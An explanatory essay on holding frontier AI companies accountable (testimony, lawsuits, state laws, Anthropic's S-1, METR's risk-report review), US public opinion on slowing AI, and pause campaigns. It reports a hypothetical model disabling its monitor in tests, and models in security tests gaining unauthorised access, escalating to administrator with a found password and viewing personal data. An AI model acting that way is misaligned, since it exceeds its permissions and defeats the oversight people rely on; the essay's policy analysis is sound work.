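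With no licensing law for frontier AI, a few executives are deciding for everyone else whether the benefits justify the risk. Defending that gamble on the grounds of its benefits overlooks who is making the choice. A dying patient might sensibly accept a 10% risk from a drug that could save them, but they would be choosing for themselves. Governments do sometimes accept risks on everyone's behalf, for instance when they license a nuclear power station, but they use a public procedure with a stated standard. A licensing law for frontier AI could answer much of the objection in the same way.

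### "Someone else would do it less carefully"

Company heads usually reply that AI would arrive anyway, from people who care less about safety. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them and learns that a more zealous man will take it if he refuses. If only the results count, George should accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be doing work he believes is wrong.

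Even if only the results count, having a careless rival is not enough to justify a careful company joining the race, because joining may also speed the race up. The decision could be close, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% if the careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence first, which would cut the risk to 15%. But the added competition raises the risk to 30% if a rival wins. The total risk is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30%, or 24%, so joining helps slightly. If competition instead raises the risk from a rival's win to 32%, the total is 25.2%, and joining makes things worse.

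A leader who says "25%" is estimating the total risk, not how much their company has added to it. But a leader who uses this distinction as a defense should be able to explain why their company lowers the total, and nobody has measured whether it does. Amodei himself admits that being at the frontier speeds up the field.

The belief is also suspiciously common. Several companies may each be more careful than their worst rival, but they can't all be the most careful. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if it could not keep its models safe. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, the world would be no safer and only the leader of the race would change. Memorandum calls this logic coherent but points out that participants in every arms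 race have used it.

A leader who is sincere about developing AI only because rivals are doing so should want rules that bind those rivals too. Amodei supports compulsory waiting periods and a government power to block models, which counts in his favour, although he rejects a pause. By the same test, politicians who cite China as the reason to continue should seek an agreement with China that each side could check.

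### Records, scorecards and testimony

Suppose that in March 2027 the chief executive of a large, publicly traded American frontier AI company says on a podcast, "We have tested our new model thoroughly, and it cannot get around our controls." Three weeks earlier, her safety team told her that the model had switched off its monitor in 4 of 200 tests designed to elicit such behavior. The model has so far harmed nobody outside the company.

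A journalist can save a leader's statements and compare them with the company's published reports, but without the test results she may find nothing that contradicts them. A public record of those statements is therefore most useful after a leak or an accident, or when a leader changes position in public, as Altman did between 2015 and 2026. It is also the main way to hold politicians to account. No securities filing or product-liability suit will hold Trump to what he says about superintelligence, but voters and reporters can ask him about it.

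Scorecards compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave no company more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Any such grade depends on what the graders choose to count, and someone who counts only the criticisms of a company, or only its defense, will get the answer they were looking for. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin drew up nine charges against Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces. They include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the dropped promise to stop, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological misuse, delaying the release of Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He called the computing deals ordinary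 business and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including the draft bill.

Congress could call the chief executive to testify under oath. Lying to Congress about something material is a crime, and a committee can subpoena documents. But in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. If a senator asks, "Are your controls adequate?", the executive can safely reply, "We're very confident in our team." Asking how many times the model disabled a monitor in the past six months would make it much harder for the executive to mislead without lying.

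What a leader admits at a hearing depends heavily on the question. On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman his own 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity, then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs. Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the AI critic Gary Marcus, remarked that Altman had never named his worst fear. A committee also has to want the answer, since the majority party largely decides whom to summon.

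### Lawsuits and whistleblowers

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. In the podcast example, nobody has been harmed, so nobody can sue. If the model later shut down a hospital's network and patients died, their families could use the test results and the podcast to argue that the company knew of the danger and hid it. A jury might then add punitive damages. The prospect of such a suit gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand.

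That incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, and the Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate.

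Someone has to disclose the test results, and California's SB 53 protects some of the people who might. If an employee responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks reports the results to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, the company may not retaliate. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for going to the press. A salesperson who saw the same results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

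It also does little for someone like Coxon, who complained that the companies' openly declared plan is reckless. Regulators can learn about that plan without secret documents.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must describe the material risks to investors in a registration statement, usually a Form S-1. Investors can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission. Once the company is public, federal law also forbids its leaders to deceive investors elsewhere, including on podcasts.

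The chief executive in the example could face serious legal trouble, because she stated a fact after seeing evidence against it, and investors might well care. But a shareholder would have to show that the falsehood caused a loss, for instance because the share price fell when the results leaked. If she had said, "I believe our controls will hold", the case against her would be harder to make. In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned registration statements, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

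Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The company told investors that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic thus disclosed that circumvention had already happened, which is important because a company can mislead investors by describing a past event as merely possible.

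The filing also discloses that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and looked at an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

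Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger. "Concerns have been raised" is much less frank than Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe". By Mowshowitz's reading, the same document also calls for a race, because it tells investors that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

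Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers what AI might cost shareholders but leaves out the harm Anthropic's products might do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would cover, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Investor disclosure was never meant to cover risks to the public. It lets a company warn of a catastrophe and then go ahead, and the warning helps to protect the company if a shareholder later sues.

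The company's legal form adds a little accountability. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although a separate trust can elect most of the board.

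### The state laws

Three states have gone further than Congress, each with a law aimed at large frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) set out the main duties and dates.

| Law | In force | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
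| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. This rule fits the podcast example better than anything else in American law, and it applies even if nobody bought shares or suffered an injury. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a chief executive who had read the test results could hardly claim that exemption.

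Her lawyers would probably argue that she was not talking about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attorney general could reasonably answer that the definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. Only the attorney general can bring the case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

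The duty to report incidents wouldn't expose the test results. California's SB 53 treats a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a critical incident if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but it exempts evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. If the model had done it in ordinary use, the developer would have to report it to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. An auditor working under the Illinois law might find the results in the company's files, but not before 2028.

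These laws punish companies for lying or reporting late. A company that honestly announced a 25% chance of catastrophe, published its framework and reported its incidents on time could comply with all of these laws. The Sanders–Casar bill would make building superintelligence itself punishable by prison.

### An outsider tests a company's claim

A company can be honest about its conclusion and still have weak grounds for it. The law rarely addresses this problem, but a competent outsider with access can assess the company's reasoning. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published on 20 October, is the best example so far.

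In a 186-page report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several separate claims: its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

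Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

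The reason for the rating matters more here than the rating itself. If the risk is low because the models have limited capability, each more capable model removes some of the protection, and a company can't reuse the same argument next year. A reader who saw only the word "low" in both documents would miss this. SB 53 wouldn't have helped either, because Anthropic's rating was an opinion, and its own critics agreed with it.

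METR had also disagreed with the company before this fairly light review. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, METR thought the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

Preparing for scrutiny can also reveal facts that a company has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models got into real systems during tests, and it disclosed three in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The count it published in July had been too low, though apparently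 no one had intended to mislead.

### Frank warnings and the temptation to keep quiet

Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. An executive who puts the danger at 25% gives future plaintiffs a quotation, so a company's lawyers could advise talking about opportunity instead. If frankness leads to lawsuits and bad headlines, the public may learn less about the danger without the danger getting any smaller.

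Anthropic's filing is much blander than what its staff say, which is some evidence that this has already begun. But share-offering documents are always bland, and leaving a danger out of one is legally risky. Amodei also hasn't stopped talking. He published his November essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

One proposal is to judge leaders by whether their conduct fits their warnings, and not to judge the warnings themselves. Calvin's list does roughly this. By that test, Anthropic has recently done slightly better than it promised. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as saying that, apart from embedded evaluators, the company would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. A month later it delayed a training run by six weeks, though this had little effect on when dangerous capabilities will arrive. OpenAI has done worse, because it gave outside evaluators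 narrower access than Altman had pledged.

Used alone, the test has a serious flaw, because it rewards complacency and so brings back the incentive to keep quiet. Suppose two companies carry out identical training runs with identical precautions, but the head of one has put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the head of the other at 1%. Only the first looks like a hypocrite, though the public faces the same danger from both.

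Accountability works better if the same rules of conduct apply to every company, whatever its leaders believe. Leaders' statements can then be used as evidence of what they knew and when they changed their minds. Regulators could also require every frontier company to publish a risk estimate and the reasoning behind it, so that leaders can't protect themselves by staying silent.

Aviation offers a model for protecting people who speak up. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop courts from treating a good-faith estimate of risk as an admission of fault, while letting them use everything the company did or concealed as evidence. Victims would lose some evidence, and a cynical company might publish a frightening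 number to gain the protection. These drawbacks seem tolerable if the rule keeps leaders talking about the danger, but nobody has tried to find out whether it would.

None of this helps much with a leader who is sincere and consistent. Trump's opposition to a slowdown fits what he says about winning, so people who think he is wrong will have to argue against the policy itself.

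## What does the public think, and what changes its mind?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want the government to keep it under human control. Far fewer choose a ban on more powerful AI when pollsters offer strict rules as the alternative. In autumn 2026, AI ranked well below the cost of living among the issues people said would decide their vote.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast?

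The best recent figure comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in and just after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was developing too quickly, by 76% to 54%. AP-NORC picks its panel at random, so its sample is more trustworthy than one made up of volunteers.

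Pew asked 5,119 adults almost the same question between 17 and 23 February. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about the right pace" and 2% for "too slowly". The two polls can't settle whether opinion moved, because another 16% told Pew they were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in AP-NORC's results picked one of the three speeds. Compared directly, the polls suggest that opinion held steady through an alarming summer. Without the unsure, Pew's "too quickly" figure would be 75%, and worry would seem to have fallen. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put "too fast" at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

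Trends are easier to see when one pollster repeats the same question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39% of respondents said AI does more harm than good. That is up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Only 9% said AI does more good than harm, and 52% said the two were equal. Among adults under 30, the share who said "more harm" reached a new high of 47%, up from 27% in 2024.

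Support for regulation has grown a little too. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% preferred strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation to promote innovation. Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people much, since 48% of daily users were worried about it, roughly the same share as among the whole public.

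CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Trump's main argument for speed, competition with China, has limited appeal. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, while about eight in ten said so about keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents could rate every goal highly, so the poll doesn't show how many would accept a Chinese lead in return for more control.

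### Would they ban superintelligence?

Two polls seem to disagree about this. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute reports that 64% of respondents thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait for proof that people can control it safely. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and it published the results three days before its Statement on Superintelligence.

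The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and had them choose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

The wordings in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) explain most of the difference.

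| Poll | Kind of AI | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Never develop it, or develop it only once it is confirmed safe and controllable (two answers added together) | 64%, including 30% for "never" |
| Bryson Gillette | Advanced AI | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | 64% support |
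| AI Policy Institute | "AI systems smarter than humans" | Agree or disagree that companies should not build them until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | Anything more powerful than today's AI | A ban until research proves such systems safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Anything more powerful than today's AI | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security measures | 21% ban, 66% mandatory measures |

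The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, which doesn't exist yet. The AI Policy Institute's ban would cover any system more powerful than those already in use, so it would stop even the next ordinary model. Someone could, without contradiction, oppose that ban and still want nobody to build superintelligence.

The alternative offered matters even more. Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory measures instead of "no regulation". The effect was smaller for data centres. 57% chose a ban over a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the data centre came with safety requirements and worker protections.

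The option that beat the ban was also worded favorably. It described models with guardrails against extreme risks, including AI "evading human control". If a law could reliably prevent that, there would be much less reason for a ban. Experts disagree about whether anyone can write such a law, but the question let respondents assume that somebody could.

Many people gave answers that fit both policies. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 82% wanted companies to demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI and 66% preferred mandatory measures to a ban, so at least 48% gave both answers. The Future of Life Institute's respondents could also support more than one approach. There, 64% supported a pause and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both.

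Sponsors of several different laws can therefore find support in these results. The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill matches the views of the 30% who said "never". The conditional prohibition in the institute's own statement fits the views of the full 64%. A bill that requires approval before release is closer to the AI Policy Institute's winning option.

Each sponsor found the most support for roughly the policy it favours, which is a reason for caution even though both published their questions. Both also gave people information before asking for their views. Bryson Gillette included claims on both sides when describing superhuman AI, but told respondents that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The AI Policy Institute mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks well before it asked about the ban. It also presented its statements about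 control without counterarguments, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody gives them a reason not to.

The AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from volunteers on commercial web panels. Its 4.2-point margin of error covers chance variation, but not differences between people who join such panels and people who don't. The institute also overstates the agreement between the parties. In one heading, it claims that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but in its own figures only 61% of them support government-led safety standards. Only 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared standards, which could make it hard to get a treaty through the Senate.

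Another poll asked people to choose between continuing AI development and pausing it. In October, CNBC found that about 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Most chose continued development even though that option offered only the prospect of regulation.

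In nearly every poll, whoever paid for it, a majority supports binding rules, but whether a majority supports stopping depends on what would be stopped, for how long, and what people would get instead.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A large majority can hold an opinion without caring enough to base their votes on it, and politicians may then ignore it safely.

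Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 640 want AI slowed down and 250 don't. If 2% of the first group would change their vote over the issue, that is about 13 people. If 10% of the second group would, perhaps because they work in the industry or own its shares, that is 25. A politician who cares only about votes should side with the minority. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 64%.)

Three weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results:

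| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| The cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

A third of adults is a large share for an issue that barely featured in earlier elections, but respondents could choose as many issues as they liked. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

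Senior congressional staff had expected AI to matter even less to voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. They answered before the Hugging Face incident and may think differently now. Among voters, 74% told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue.

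Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September had given Republicans a small edge. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. People who care a great deal about AI may therefore have no obvious party to vote for, which makes it harder for their worry to affect elections.

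### Jobs, data centres and loss of control

Most people who worry about AI are probably thinking of job losses, although they also want it kept under control. Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In May, 78% told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose first worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on the highway day and night.

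The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74% of respondents were concerned about power concentrating in technology companies, while 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race.

When pollsters list the dangers of AI, people treat nearly all of them as serious. Of Bryson Gillette's respondents, 61% thought mass unemployment was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 64% thought the same about systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. 66% thought human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten people put a high priority on protecting workers, and about eight in ten on human control. These ratings show that people take both job loss and loss of control seriously, but they don't show which worry would get people to attend a public meeting.

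Data centres apparently can change the public's mind about AI. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces "a public acceptance test" when it takes physical form in a particular place. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose one in their local area, and that 48% of all Americans oppose it strongly. CNBC found 63% opposed and 13% in favour. Even among MAGA supporters, 40% were opposed and 29% in favour.

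A campaign against superintelligence could try to recruit these opponents, but many of them object to the building and might accept it in another county. People worried about their jobs have a more direct interest in slowing AI itself, though they may prefer retraining or a tax to a treaty on training runs.

### What people think outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most countries surveyed. In spring 2025, Pew surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

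British opinion looks closer to American opinion. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for another advocate, ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 87% favoured making developers prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that support for a ban would have been lower if respondents had been able to choose strict rules instead.

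Pew's 25 countries did not include China, where public opinion would matter most to a two-country deal. The usual figure quoted for China comes from a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 83% of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The question was also about products and services, and a person can like a translation app and still not want anyone to build a machine that could overthrow the government. The survey suggests that Chinese city-dwellers like AI, but it is poor evidence about whether they would support a halt to superintelligence.

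### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of warnings about extinction from AI often say they distract from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then rated their concern about various dangers.

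The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This large study set out to find a distraction effect, and it is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply push out the other. Hoes dismissed catastrophic risks as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to the phrase but notes that any bias behind it would have worked against the finding.

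The experiments don't rule out that attention to one AI danger distracts institutions from another. A reader can rate both dangers as serious, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose between a hearing on biased hiring software and one on superintelligence. Newspapers and charitable foundations face similar choices. Critics worried about this competition need evidence about committees and budgets, which a survey of readers can't provide.

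Headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, but AI's present harms still worried them more. Campaigners' messages about extinction may therefore work best on people who already have some other reason to distrust AI.

### Which messages and messengers work?

Respondents to a Bryson Gillette survey said they would most trust university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody, and the share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. A campaign might therefore find its most sympathetic audience unusually hard to reach through experts.

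Whom people say they trust is weak evidence of who can persuade them. To measure persuasion, an experimenter would give several randomly chosen groups the same warning, attribute it to a different source for each group, such as a professor or a company head, and compare how far each group's views moved. A chief executive who warns against his own product may persuade people because they don't expect the warning from him, but whether he persuades them more than a professor does is still a guess.

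People who know more about AI seem to be more cautious about it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bryson Gillette scored people on how accurately they judged what AI can already do. In the group with the highest scores, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, compared with 49% in the lowest. But the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believed the worst about AI would get those questions right, so the score partly measured worry rather than knowledge. People who claimed expert knowledge or used AI often were more open to leaving decisions to the companies.

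*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 national survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning it, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These correlations are consistent with the idea that alarming people increases support for limits, but a general distrust of big business could also lead people both to see more risk and to support limits.

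Election campaigns have tested messages on a far larger scale. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed a complete archive of 146 experiments by American campaigns, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements differed slightly in how well they worked, but the usual theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which would do better. If well-funded professionals can't tell in advance which message will work, activists should not rely too heavily on instinct when choosing a message on AI, and should test several.

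### How long do the effects last?

Most experiments on AI messages measure opinion within minutes of people seeing the message, so they are weak evidence of what people will think at the next election. Research on other subjects suggests that the effect of a single message usually fades. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomised when and where about $2 million of television advertising ran in a campaign for governor of Texas. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect had mostly disappeared within about a week.

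The effects of a conversation can last longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) had canvassers in Miami hold ten-minute doorstep conversations in which they asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. This approach may not work for superintelligence, because few voters have had an experience they can compare it with, although losing a job to a machine might serve for some.

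A campaign for a slowdown may gain more by making AI a higher priority for voters than by persuading more of them that it is moving too fast. Even a very effective advertisement that raised the share saying "too fast" from 64% to 67% would change little in Congress. Making AI as important to voters as health care would change much more, but it would require roughly doubling the 35% who now count AI among their main issues. An experiment to test whether a message makes AI a higher priority would ask participants weeks after they saw it which issues they cared about, without mentioning AI first.

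### What happens when citizens deliberate?

People may answer an ordinary poll after giving the subject very little thought. In a deliberative poll, researchers recruit a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The researchers survey the participants before and after, and ideally also survey a similar group that did not take part.

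The method can have lasting effects. In 2019, researchers led by James Fishkin of Stanford brought together more than 500 randomly selected American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, which included immigration and health care but not superintelligence. About a year later, the participants voted differently from a comparison group.

Citizens have deliberated about AI, but mostly on narrower questions than how to respond to superintelligence. In 2023 Meta and Stanford brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, mainly to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. In 2024 the Belgian government had 60 randomly chosen citizens spend three weekends on the future of AI in the European Union. Two English citizens' juries in 2019, with 36 members in total, considered whether accuracy or explanations matter more in an AI system. They preferred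 accuracy in medicine but put more weight on explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. That their answers varied by use is a mildly encouraging sign that the public can handle a complicated choice about AI.

One survey did concern extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience's views before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, including how high a priority they thought the risk should be. But people who choose to attend such a talk are not a random sample of the public, and they may feel some pressure to agree with the author they have just heard.

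A deliberative poll on superintelligence would have to bring together Christiano, sceptics such as Erdil, and someone to speak for the patients who would wait longer for a cure if development slowed. It should also let participants choose between carrying on, mandatory standards, a temporary pause and a prohibition, since ordinary polls offer only two of these at a time. The organisers would face a difficulty that a panel on pensions avoids, because experts disagree about whether superintelligence will exist within three years or thirty. Citizens, like governments, would have to decide what to do without knowing which estimate is right.

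## What are campaigns asking for, and what can one person do?

An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults, or about 170 million people, think AI is developing too quickly, but the known marches to slow it down have drawn dozens or hundreds. Since 2023, campaigners have tried to turn more of that concern into public pressure, with demands ranging from a six-month pause to a prohibition on superintelligence.

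### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. No frontier company announced a pause. Many of the experts who signed hadn't expected one, but hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, hurry regulators and get the public's attention.

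Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, but it didn't commit them to any specific action.

The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, is more demanding than that sentence but narrower than the pause letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Ordinary AI development could continue. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual definition. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers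 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets a lower threshold of "most" tasks.

Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported more than 50,000, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's website showed 134,015.

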